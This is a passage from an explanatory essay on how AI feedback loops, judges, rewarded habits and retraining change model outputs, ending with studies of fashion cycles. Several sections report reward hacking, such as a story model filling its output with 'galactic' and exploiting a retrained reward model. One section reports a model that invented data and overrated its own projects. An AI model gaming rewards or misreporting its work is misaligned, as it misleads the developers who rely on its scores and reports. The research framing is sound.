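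*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman et al., 2026) compared revision with and without a judge's reports. A fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol drafted patents that the judge first marked at 5.43 out of 10. After the last round of revision, they reached 6.71 with the reports and 6.33 without them, so revision without feedback produced about 70% of the gain. The same judge gave all these marks, and a patent attorney who assessed 22 drafts marked them 1.85 points lower on average. The attorney and the judge ranked the drafts' figures similarly (a correlation of 0.83), but their marks for the patent claims, which define what the patent protects, were almost uncorrelated (0.10). Revisions that raise the judge's marks for the claims may therefore not raise the attorney's.

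### Whether models favour their own writing

A model that prefers its own prose is a poor judge of its own drafts. In Alexander (2026), *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, seven models produced data-science projects and graded their own and one another's work. On average, a model graded its own final projects about nine percentage points higher than the other six models did. The gap ranged from 37 points higher for Claude Haiku 4.5 to seven points lower for Claude Opus 5.5. Models that graded themselves generously also tended to grade the others generously, so not all of the difference is self-preference.

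A model may also favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a model favours its own wrong answer, persisted on questions the model handles badly, but it decreased when the judge reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

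A model can misjudge answers to a hard question for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how a model votes when one of the answers is its own with how it votes when another model's answer replaces it. With this control, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

Models may share a taste for machine prose in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. The analysis describes the share of trials in which judge j chose generator i's text over the human one as

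y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij

Here μ is the overall level, a_i is the general appeal of the generator's text, b_j is the judge's general liking for model-written text, and e_ij is the remaining error. The term γ applies only when the judge wrote the text itself. Its estimated value was 1.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and its true value was unlikely to exceed about four. The models' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

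The models tested were from 2024 or earlier and chose between short texts. If current models are similar, using a judge model from a different company would remove any bias toward the writing model's own style, but most of the gap between models' and readers' preferences would remain.

### Pictures and captions

A loop can drift without any judge. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a sentence and a second model, LLaVA, describe the picture in at most 50 words, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran this loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different sentences, at seven levels of randomness in the captions. One run started with a prime minister studying a peace deal, passed through a library and ended in a luxurious red room.

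Runs with unrelated beginnings often ended in similar scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and cities at night. The researchers call the result "visual elevator music". More randomness made the captions vary more from one round to the next, but the runs still ended in much the same scenes.

Hintze and colleagues sort the 700 endings into 12 motifs, but the sorting is rough. Their clustering method divides any collection into groups, and it found more groups in the runs at each level of randomness than in all the runs together. Some of the groups are also broad, such as sports and action imagery.

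The captions seem to matter more than the pictures. When the researchers tried 16 pairings of other image generators and captioning models, the choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed between rounds, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2%. A 50-word caption leaves out most of a picture, so the generator fills the gaps with likely details. The captioner also had instructions to use "vivid, artistic terms", which may have pushed ordinary scenes towards storms and cathedrals. An editing model that receives the whole abstract loses nothing between rounds, which may be why Wu's texts stayed close to the originals while the pictures drifted far from theirs.

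### Separate contexts, other judges and stopping rules

The easiest remedy is to start a new conversation for every judgement and show the judge only the current text. In Pan's experiment, marks given this way stayed close to the human raters'. That judge did not guide the revisions, so the result supports using fresh contexts to measure quality but doesn't show that they lead to better essays. Fresh contexts also don't make a weak judge accurate. In Alexander's experiment, every writer began each round in a new session, but Haiku 4.5 still overrated its own work.

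Alexander tried a different model as judge, which Pan and colleagues did not. The other graders gave Haiku's final projects 45% when Opus 5.5 guided the revisions and 36% when Haiku guided itself. GPT-6 Sol, a stronger model, earned 95% with Opus as its guide and 91% with Haiku. These results suggest choosing a judge at least as capable as the author, though each figure comes from only three runs and no people checked the grades.

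Alexander also ran the loop without feedback, giving the writers the same extra time. The projects averaged 78% with feedback and 74% without, excluding those by Haiku, which had often invented its data and needed a grader to object to it. Most of the improvement that a developer credits to the judge in a loop may therefore come from the second attempt itself.

Another remedy is to let a judge reject revisions. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a model that revised without this check produced longer and longer answers, and its ninth answer beat its sixth only 40% of the time. Results were better when a judge compared each new answer with the old one and the loop stopped once the new one no longer won. The check is useful because models often revise when they shouldn't. According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), they change their answers more often than people do, and the changes do harm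 about as often as good. However, the check doesn't correct the judge's own biases, so a judge that favors caveats would still accept revisions that add them.

Wu's definition of a settled text can also serve as a stopping rule. The loop ends after two small revisions in a row, which saves money and prevents pointless rewording. But the rule can't detect that readers preferred an earlier version, and it might not stop a reviewing loop like Liao's, in which the text keeps growing.

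A fixed limit of one to three revisions is simpler and fits most of the evidence. In Alexander's experiment, the first revision added 13 percentage points and the second added five. About half of the score changes in the last round were no larger than the differences between a grader's repeated marks for the same project. In *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026), a system that wrote surveys of scientific literature got its best results from the third revision, and the results changed little afterwards. Some texts need no revision. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), when experts chose an original answer as the best, they judged 42% of the time that it needed no further improvement. The study recommends refining only answers that fall below a usable standard.

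None of these limits uses readers' judgement. A developer can keep every version from a few dozen loops and have readers compare them without knowing their order. For Pan's essays, such a test would probably have supported stopping after the first revision, then correcting only grammar and punctuation.

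## How a rewarded habit spreads through rounds of training

Unlike a habit that develops in a self-critique loop, a habit rewarded during training can outlast the conversation. It can even outlast the model, because the model's outputs may be used to train the next one. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins probably spread this way, although OpenAI had to reconstruct the process afterwards. Other researchers have since deliberately introduced a habit into an image generator, which makes the causes easier to separate.

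### The goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include both. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. It did not find this especially alarming at the time. A single goblin in an answer can be charming, and the habit did not show up as a drop in test scores.

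Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time the usage data pointed to a source. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, "Nerdy", included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, goblin mentions were about 78 times as common with the personality as without it.

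The instruction asked for playfulness, so it could explain some of this without training. To check the role of training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher. That percentage does not show how much higher they scored, but the difference need not have been large, since an algorithm such as GRPO can turn a small, consistent difference in scores into a strong push toward the higher-scoring outputs.

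Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned goblins during training, with and without the instruction, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without it started much lower. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit rewarded in one kind can also appear in the other.

OpenAI then searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were relevant. The company proposes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention creatures. Creatures then become more common in the model's outputs, some of those outputs become fine-tuning data, and the model trained on them uses the words even more readily.

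The evidence is stronger for some parts of this loop than for others:

| Claim | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favoured creatures | Higher scores for creature versions in 76.2% of datasets | That this made creatures more common |
| The habit spread to other answers | Similar proportional growth with and without the instruction | That it transferred from the Nerdy training |
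| The habit passed through the data | Many creature examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | That these examples strengthened it |

OpenAI could have tested these inferences by training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, then fine-tuning copies with and without the creature examples. It reports neither comparison, and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

Later events fit the proposed loop but don't prove it. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, but perhaps only because users could no longer choose the setting that produced most of the mentions. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its fine-tuning data could be responsible, but its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have acted on it directly.

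As a stopgap, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 an extra instruction in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes its opening words: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons". The instruction makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question. It changes the model's behaviour only in Codex and does not alter the model's weights.

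A single word can also spread to almost every output within one training run. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-weight model to write stories, using the LitBench reward model described earlier. After 200 steps, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. In a second experiment, on counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. As with the goblins, repeated patterns also spread to text that wasn't rewarded, in this case the reasoning that the model wrote before its answers, which the reward model never scored.

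### A critic that likes sunsets

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, studied a training loop in which a critic gives written corrections instead of scores. An image generator, the student, draws a picture from a user's prompt. If the critic, a vision-language model, finds an error, it writes a more explicit prompt. A copy of the generator, the teacher, receives the new prompt, and training adjusts the student to produce from the user's prompt what the teacher would produce from the critic's.

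Suppose the user asks for "four brown monkeys" and the student draws three. The critic cannot fix this by correcting the number in the prompt, which is already four. It has to add something, so it describes a family of four brown monkeys on a mossy log in warm sunset light. The student learns about the log and the light along with the number. The critic in these experiments typically expanded a ten-word prompt to between 22 and 25 words. In 59% to 74% of its revisions, it added a setting or lighting that nobody had requested.

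To measure how such additions spread, the researchers told the critic to add warm sunset light to every revision, while its diagnosis of errors stayed the same. They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two existing methods. One copies the teacher directly, and the other also pushes the student away from a short description of the failed picture, "three brown monkeys".

Before training, 2.2% of the student's pictures showed a sunset. With a frozen teacher, one that stayed the same throughout, the share passed 80% by the fifth round under both methods. When the latest student replaced the teacher at the start of each round, the second method reached 98% within two rounds. The critic's preference was constant in all these runs. The refreshed teacher sped up the change because it had already learned to draw sunsets when it received the critic's next prompt.

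Li and colleagues explain the result by splitting the training update into parts. Let v(p) be the direction in which the teacher would change a noisy image when given prompt p. The four prompts are:

- c, the user's prompt: "four brown monkeys"
- h, the user's words with the error: "three brown monkeys"
- r, the critic's full description with four monkeys
- r′, the critic's full description with three monkeys

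Copying the teacher moves the student by v(r) − v(c), which equals

[ v(r) − v(r′) ] − [ v(c) − v(h) ] + [ v(r′) − v(h) ]

The first bracket is the fix, changing three monkeys to four, in the critic's wording, and the second is the same fix in the user's wording. They have opposite signs and largely cancel. This leaves the third bracket, which is the difference between two descriptions of the same wrong picture, namely the mossy log and the sunset. Measurements on 1,146 failed pictures agreed with this account. In the noisy early stage, when an image's layout forms, only 5.7% of the update's squared length lay in the direction of the fix.

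The second method adds v(r) − v(h) to the teacher's response to the user's prompt. This recovers the fix but keeps the whole rewrite.

The remedy, Hindsight Twins, keeps only the first bracket. The critic writes its description with a gap in it, and the program fills the gap once with "four" and once with "three". Both versions contain the log and the sunset, so subtracting one version from the other removes them. However, changing a word can also change how a text encoder represents the words around it, so the researchers copy the representation of the surrounding words from one version to the other.

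With this method, the share of the student's pictures that showed sunsets stayed below 4%, even with a refreshed teacher. The score for following the prompt rose from 19.6 to 30.2, while the second method lowered it to 16.0 under the same critic. When the researchers restored the rewrite at a quarter of its strength in the second method, 95.4% of the pictures showed sunsets.

An instruction to add a sunset every time is an extreme case, but a weaker, unplanned preference also grew. The ordinary critic mentioned warm light in 4.5% of its revisions. In one run with the rewrite restored at full strength, 25.9% of the pictures had sunsets.

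Li and colleagues introduced random mistakes by replacing a quarter or half of the critic's usable corrections with corrections meant for other pictures. With half of them replaced, the score under Hindsight Twins fell from 30.9 to 28.4, but no new visual habit appeared. The wrong corrections pulled the student in different directions and mostly cancelled out, whereas the sunsets all pulled it in the same direction, so their effect accumulated with every round.

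A critic that makes frequent, unrelated mistakes may therefore do less lasting damage than one that diagnoses every error correctly but always adds the same flourish. A developer who checks only how often a critic is right could misjudge which one is more harmful. Even with rules meant to limit the critic's rewriting, the two older methods produced sunsets in 75.5% and 99.3% of pictures.

Hindsight Twins requires an error that the critic can confine to a phrase, such as a wrong number or colour. If a reader finds the harbour poem flat, there is no specific wrong word to replace, and it is unclear what the two matching descriptions would be.

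### Words lost by chance

Sunsets and goblins became more common because training favoured them. Repeated training can also remove words that nobody dislikes. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, explains how, using simple models that learn from a body of text, generate a new one and then learn from that. Riis calls this drift, the geneticists' term for random changes in how common a gene is. This meaning of drift is narrower than the drift in style discussed so far, because the changes have no preferred direction.

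Suppose a word makes up a share p of the text, and a round consists of M words drawn independently. The chance that the word does not appear at all is

(1 − p)^M

A word used once per 100,000 words has about a 30% chance (0.99999^120,000) of not appearing in a round of 120,000 words. A word used once per thousand words is practically certain to appear. The expected frequency of both words stays the same from one round to the next, but the rare word's frequency fluctuates more relative to its average. If it drops to zero in a model that never produces words missing from its training data, the word cannot come back.

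Riis ran twelve rounds on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that generates each word from the two before it. The table shows how much of the original vocabulary and three-word sequences remained.

| Author | Words left, a quarter of the text replaced each round | Words left, all replaced | Three-word sequences left, all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | 86.0% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
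| Austen | 84.7% | 44.9% | 16.9% |
| Darwin | 82.5% | 40.8% | 16.5% |

Three-word sequences disappear faster than single words because all three words must survive and appear in the same order. When a distinctive two-word context disappears, the model falls back on a single word or on general word frequencies, and its prose becomes more generic. The loss is sometimes welcome. When Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text, the same process reduced them, although it also removed rare correct words.

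Riis does not claim that modern language models follow these equations. Modern models give unseen words some probability, so a lost word could return, and companies train them on far more than 120,000 words. The calculation also helps rule out chance as an explanation for the goblins. Random loss leaves a word's expected frequency unchanged, and at ChatGPT's scale a word's overall rate would fluctuate very little, so a 175% rise needs some cause that favours the word.

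Riis calls such causes *selection* and compares two rules for what gets published. Under the first, models publish text according to how common such text already is. The text then settles into a state where a model with a longer memory predicts it no better than one with a short memory. Under the second, a standard of quality determines what gets published, and patterns that a short-memory model cannot produce persist if the standard requires them.

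For a computer program, a test can provide such a standard. Riis warns that for open-ended prose, selection may just reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Long-range structure in poems could survive if a judge picks them for their well-planned endings, but could weaken if it picks the most familiar ones. Selection also had a drawback in the Doyle experiment, where a filter that looked five words ahead and avoided dead ends kept the model supplied with familiar contexts for longer but made the text more repetitive.

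A filter also removes failed attempts. This may help a later model that only has to imitate finished work, but it could hurt one that has to learn how to revise, because that model wouldn't see what went wrong in the rejected drafts.

### Retraining on what people choose

People often do the selecting. The image service Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and users request a larger version of the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset contains these enlarged pictures, so a generator trained on it learns from images that another generator made and users selected.

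Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this continues for many rounds. In each round, a model produces K candidate pictures and a person picks one, following the Bradley–Terry rule extended to more than two options. The next model learns to imitate the picked pictures, and its training data includes no scores or rejected pictures.

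When K is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, and rescales the total to one. After t rounds, the result is the same as reinforcement learning with the penalty coefficient β set to 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1. In the earlier example, where 60% of readers prefer plain poems to ornate ones, ten rounds produce the same odds of 58 to 1 in favor of a plain poem.

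A smaller choice slows the change. If readers choose between only two poems at a time, the same formula puts plain poems at 55% after one round and 89% after ten. Mixing the original data back in at every round can stop the takeover. With two poems per choice and original data that is half plain and half ornate, the shares settle as follows:

| Original data in each round | Plain poems in the long run |
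|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 55% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, without original data, the average reward rises to the highest level the first model could reach and the variation in reward vanishes. Each round's gain depends on how much the outputs still differ in reward, so improvement slows as the people choosing come to see them as equally good. Choosing among outputs also can't add new kinds of output, so if the first model could never have written a certain kind of poem, no number of rounds will produce one. When training also includes original data, the average reward still ends up above its starting level, and the model stays within a bounded distance of the original.

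The proofs assume that each new model reproduces its training data perfectly and that people's preferences never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences change. They find that when the model trains only on users' choices, an output with a large enough head start can dominate permanently. With enough reference data, the model settles into the same stable mixture of outputs from any starting point.

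Models can also train on one another's outputs when their text and pictures end up on the web. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) analyse two such models, whose users may want different things, in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. For an isolated model, more human selection always brings the outputs closer to what its users like. With two models, it can have the opposite effect, because a change in the first model alters the second, whose outputs then become training data for the first. The two models still stabilise if both train on enough real data in each round, but the result may not be one that either group of users prefers.

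The experiments behind this theory are much simpler than a commercial training pipeline. Many use CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of object. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the simulated users preferred aeroplanes, and the generator produced more and more of them. When attackers manipulated the users' choices, a limited amount of real data was not enough to undo the damage.

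### Models that grade their own work

A model can also choose the answers itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, write several answers to each prompt and grade them. Training then made the highest-graded answer more probable relative to the lowest-graded one. After three rounds, the model was better at both following instructions and grading. It beat an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which another language model compares the answers.

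Yuan's team first fine-tuned the model on examples of grading, but later rounds trained it only to answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving limits the quality of the feedback and leads to reward hacking. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore gives the model a third role, grading its own grading, and adds a correction for the tendency to favour long answers. The same model still fills all three roles, so a preference that affects every role could go unnoticed.

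*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. This reward contains no information from outside the model. Like the typicality bonus described earlier, it widens any gap between probabilities. If β is 1 and each round uses the latest model as the reference, a story ending that starts out four times as likely as an equally good one becomes 16 times as likely after one round and 256 times as likely after two. This may help when the most common answer is usually correct, but in stories it makes the model repeat a habitual choice almost every time.

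Later systems bring in some outside evidence. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes using the model as its own critic for subjective tasks such as creative writing. The critic starts from preference data and compares answers in pairs using several rubrics, some written by people for particular kinds of request. During reinforcement learning, it also trains on tasks with checkable answers, and the developers expect this training to improve its judgement elsewhere. Learning to recognize correct proofs could well help the critic spot contradictions in a story, but it is less clear that it would help the critic judge dialogue.

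K2's rubrics include rules to prevent answers from opening with praise for the user or the question, or from explaining why they are good answers. Such rules would penalize the self-praise that other policies learned in the experiments described earlier. The rubrics can also create a new habit, because they penalize hedging and reward a single clear answer. The report acknowledges that the model may therefore sometimes sound more certain than it should.

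In July 2025, the finished K2 model ranked fifth on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by people. That ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it does not isolate the effect of the self-critique.

Two systems limit self-judgement in other ways. In *SIGMA* (2026), a model grades its own answers, but it judges each criterion in a separate call that shows only the task and the answer, not the reasoning behind it. This stops one verdict from influencing the next, though a preference built into the weights would be present in every call. *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge alongside the writer and requires that the labels for the judge's training pairs not depend on its own verdicts. According to the paper, training could otherwise reinforce the judge's biases.

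### Fresh data, audits and filters

Fresh human data slows every kind of change described here. It can bring back rare words and limit a popular style's share of the output. How much it helps depends on the quantity. In the poem calculation, plain poems still rise from half of the output to 79% with 10% original data. The data also has to come from people, which is becoming harder to guarantee, as Schaeffer's team found in its pilot with paid writers.

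Human data does not correct a faulty reward, either. If the Nerdy reward had stayed in place, training on human essays without goblins would have worked against its effect, but the model would still have earned reward for mentioning goblins.

An audit is a search for that reason. OpenAI's version compares answers to the same task that differ in one feature and checks which receives the higher reward. This is fairly easy once someone suspects a particular word. At OpenAI, users' complaints and a researcher's hunch raised that suspicion months before the company found the cause.

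In Baldo and colleagues' method, a language model reads 32 of the policy's outputs every five training steps, with labels showing which ones training is about to reinforce. It looks for an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour and writes a penalty for it. A smaller model then checks every new output against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the output's reward by half a point. The method drops a penalty when none of the sampled outputs triggers it any more.

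With the reward model alone, the story writer's score on a creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. With the penalties, it peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, even though the reward model scored its stories lower. The benchmark is only a substitute for readers, but the counselling experiment showed the same pattern on a different benchmark.

The method corrects habits only after they have appeared. The word "okay" spread through the counselling replies just as fast as before until a penalty explicitly targeted it. Retraining the reward model on the habits the audit had found was not enough either, because the policy still learned to exploit the new version. This suggests that audits have to continue for as long as training does.

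*EvoRS*, from a separate team (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also inspects the reward every five steps, for writing and role-play. It can change both the criteria and how they turn into points. If a story-grading scale gives nearly every draft a high mark, for instance, new criteria may help less than a deduction for a specific fault. The system tries each proposed change on the same recent outputs and keeps the old reward if none improves on it. Three LLM judges all preferred the resulting models to those trained with four other rubric methods.

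An audit works best on features that are easy to name. A program can count the word "galactic", but detecting a tendency to end every story with a reconciliation takes a reader or a model that is looking for it. Someone also has to decide whether the habit is a fault. Li's sunsets were clearly unrequested, but a user who enjoys a nerdy assistant may like it to mention goblins occasionally.

Filtering removes examples of a known habit before the next model learns from them. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and also filtered out training data that contained them. A crude word filter would also discard fairy tales and questions about pigeons, and most uses of "frog" were unrelated to the habit.

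A filter can also miss the habit. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) reports that when researchers restricted the vocabulary a model could use, traces of its trait still appeared in combinations of the permitted symbols. If the goblins came from a general playfulness, deleting every mention of them might leave the playfulness in the data, and it could show up in another word.

A developer can test a filter before relying on it by fine-tuning two small copies of the model, one on the filtered data and one on the full set, and counting the suspected words in their answers to ordinary questions. A third copy, trained on the full set minus the same number of random examples, shows how much of any difference comes from having less data. Readers who don't know which copy wrote which answer can then look for habits that nobody thought to count.

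## Fashion cycles and judges that change with what they judge

Blind comparisons can reveal habits that nobody thought to count, but they record readers' taste only when the comparison is made, and taste can change quickly. Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues report in *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (2013) that the American Kennel Club registered about 2,500 Irish setter puppies in 1961, over 60,000 in 1974 and only about 3,000 in 1986. A model trained in 1974 to predict which dogs Americans wanted would soon have become inaccurate.

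A developer can keep a judge fixed, retrain it on the policy's own outputs, or retrain it on new human ratings. The best choice depends partly on why people's tastes change.

### Popular dogs and better dogs

Dog breeds don't seem to have become popular because they were better dogs. Ghirlanda and colleagues compared four measures of each breed's popularity between 1926 and 2005 with 14 aspects of its behaviour, such as trainability and aggression towards strangers. Two of the 56 correlations were significant at the usual threshold, when about three would be expected by chance. Longer-lived breeds weren't more popular either. Breeds with more inherited disorders were more popular, although popularity may have caused some of the disorders by encouraging careless breeding.

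Films had a clearer effect on breed popularity. *Dog Movie Stars and Dog Breed Popularity* (Ghirlanda, Acerbi and Herzog, 2014) compared registrations before and after the release of 29 films with dogs in leading roles. Labrador registrations were growing by 452 a year before *The Incredible Journey* came out in 1963, and by 2,223 a year over the next decade. After the ten films with the largest effects, people registered over 800,000 more dogs than earlier trends predicted. Film-makers also tended to pick breeds already becoming more popular, so a trend may have put a breed on screen and the film may then have strengthened the trend. Winning the Westminster dog show, where experts choose the winner, did not make a breed more popular.

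Dogs can be judged by their health and behaviour, whatever the fashion. Most poems have no such standard, so it is harder to tell whether a new style of poetry is better or just newer.

### Status, chance and copied preferences

One explanation of fashion, which dates back at least to the eighteenth century, is that people copy those of higher status. The people being copied then drop the style to stay distinct, and everyone else drops it too. A simpler explanation is that people copy one another at random and some styles become common by luck, much as rare words disappeared by luck in Riis's experiments.

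Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012), in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, propose that people copy one another's preferences as well as the things themselves. In their simplest model, a person may wear a purple coat, like purple coats, do both or do neither. People meet in pairs, and one may copy the other. Someone who likes the coats is more likely to copy a person who wears one. The fashion then has four phases:

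1. A liking for purple coats spreads. The simplest model doesn't explain this phase and starts once it has happened.
2. Many people like the coats but few wear them. When a fan meets a wearer, the fan often gets a coat too, so the coats spread.
3. Fans keep copying other wearers, including wearers who don't care about the coats, and pick up their indifference. The liking fades while the coats are still common.
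4. Indifferent wearers meet people without coats and give theirs up.

The third phase occurs because fans are easier to influence than indifferent wearers. Suppose a fan copies an indifferent wearer's attitude in 60% of meetings, while an indifferent wearer copies a fan's in 30%. With 100 meetings of each kind, 60 fans stop liking the coats and 30 indifferent wearers start liking them. In this model, giving away coats can't start a fashion if too few people like them, because the starting number of wearers makes no difference.

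A second version of the model gives people many traits and likings, and can also explain the first phase. A liking spreads if someone whom others often copy happens to have it. In the simulations, changes in liking preceded changes in popularity by about a fifth of a trait's lifetime on average.

Acerbi and colleagues compared simulations of the three explanations with records of American first names and dog breeds. A few names and breeds are very common while most are rare, and those that gain popularity quickly also tend to lose it quickly.

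| Explanation | A few common, most rare | Fast rise followed by fast fall |
|---|---|---|
| Status | No, nothing stays common for long | Yes |
| Random copying | Yes | No |
| Copied preferences | Yes | Yes |

The simple status model can't produce a lasting favourite such as the name Mary, because its leaders abandon anything that becomes common. The researchers accept that a more elaborate version might do better. Their own model reproduces the overall patterns, but the crucial third phase remains untested because the records don't measure how much people liked a name or a breed.

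### Eight million albums

Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner (2019) offer a fourth explanation, *counter-dominance signalling*, in *Fashion and Art Cycles Are Driven by Counter-Dominance Signals of Elite Competition*. They argue that people who set a style want others to copy it, because imitation shows their influence. The style changes when outsiders challenge them with a contrasting one, as postmodern architects did when they added ornament that modernists had rejected.

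They tested it on almost eight million albums from Discogs, a user-built database. They described each of 422 musical styles by the instruments on its albums, giving less weight to instruments that appear in most styles. They then compared the ten most popular styles, the ten fastest-growing styles outside that group, and random samples of the less popular ones. Popularity here means a style's share of new releases, so it reflects what musicians recorded more directly than what listeners enjoyed.

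Over five-year periods, less popular styles became more like the popular ones. This is evidence of imitation, because the chance of this result without imitation would have been less than one in 1,000.

If leaders abandon a style to escape imitators, the leading styles should resemble the fastest-growing styles of five years earlier. The researchers found no evidence of this overall (p = 0.68), but some in folk music.

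Fast-growing styles differed from the popular ones more than other less popular styles did, as counter-dominance predicts. If new fashions emerged at random, we would expect no such difference, and one this large would be very unlikely (p < 10⁻⁸).

Boredom would also predict it, since listeners who are tired of guitars may welcome synthesizers whether or not the musicians are challenging anyone. The researchers tested neither boredom nor the copied-preference model, and they conclude only that, of the mechanisms they considered, counter-dominance is the least likely to be ruled out. Failing to find leaders moving away from their imitators doesn't prove that it never happens.

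### Boredom and the demand for novelty

The psychologist Colin Martindale based a theory of art history on boredom. *Aesthetic Evolution* (Martindale, 1986) argues that people prefer moderately stimulating works and that works become less stimulating with repetition, so artists have to keep adding novelty. An audience's boredom can outlast any one reader because its members are replaced gradually, and newcomers have to catch up with the rest.

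According to Martindale, poets first look for stranger images within an existing style. When those become too hard to find, they change the style, and simple images feel fresh again. He tested this on about 3,000 words from each of 109 British poets born between 1490 and 1949. A computer measured features such as rare words, word length and variation in phrase length. The combined score rose steadily, even among the neoclassical poets, who praised order and simplicity. The *Annual Register*, a yearly prose chronicle, showed no such rise between 1770 and 1970. Dreamlike content, measured with a word list, rose and fell in cycles and tended to fall when a new style began.

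The steady rise is better evidence than the cycles. In a later analysis, Martindale looked for cycles in Beethoven's music after averaging neighbouring years, and his model explained 50% of the variation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) applied the same method to random numbers 1,000 times in *In which Dunning-Krueger meets Slutsky-Yule, and they make music together*. It typically explained 43% of the variation and exceeded Martindale's figure in 28% of the runs, so the averaging alone could have created the apparent cycles.

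Shalizi believes demand for novelty may drive some artistic changes but doubts that it is a universal law. He quotes a historian's account of Chinese painters who worked in old styles for generations without feeling a need for something new. One painter was happy to write on a 1692 landscape that it was a copy of a copy. How soon people tire of a style seems to depend partly on whether their culture values novelty.

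Repetition can also help people enjoy something. In *Aesthetic experience models human learning*, Starr (2023) argues that people learn what to expect from art and take pleasure in improving their predictions. New music often sounds wrong until listeners understand how its notes fit together. Starr describes a study of chord sequences from pop songs in which listeners took great pleasure in an unexpected chord when they had been confident about what would come next. More exposure to a style can therefore make people like it more or less, depending on how much they still have to learn.

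### How other people's choices create hits

People whose tastes stay the same may still choose differently when they see what others have chosen. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in the Music Lab experiment, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked.

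Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight separate "worlds". Every song started with no downloads in each world, and participants saw only their own world's counts. Because every world had the same songs, the worlds showed eight possible histories of the same market.

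Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts, and a song's success varied more between worlds. Both effects were stronger when the website ranked songs by popularity. The study measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with 2,930 participants whose preferences and backgrounds were quite different.

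Readers who can see earlier votes may upvote a story partly because it is already popular. Reward models trained on public votes, such as LitBench's, which learned from Reddit, may then mistake some effects of chance early votes for signs of quality. Hiding the vote counts while people rate stories would reduce this effect.

### When a trait and a preference grow together

The models above concern people who copy or react to one another, but a trait and a preference for it can also change together through inheritance. The biologist Ronald Fisher suggested that a bird's long tail might evolve this way. Females who prefer long tails choose long-tailed males, and their offspring tend to inherit genes for both the tail and the preference, so the preference becomes more common as the tail does.

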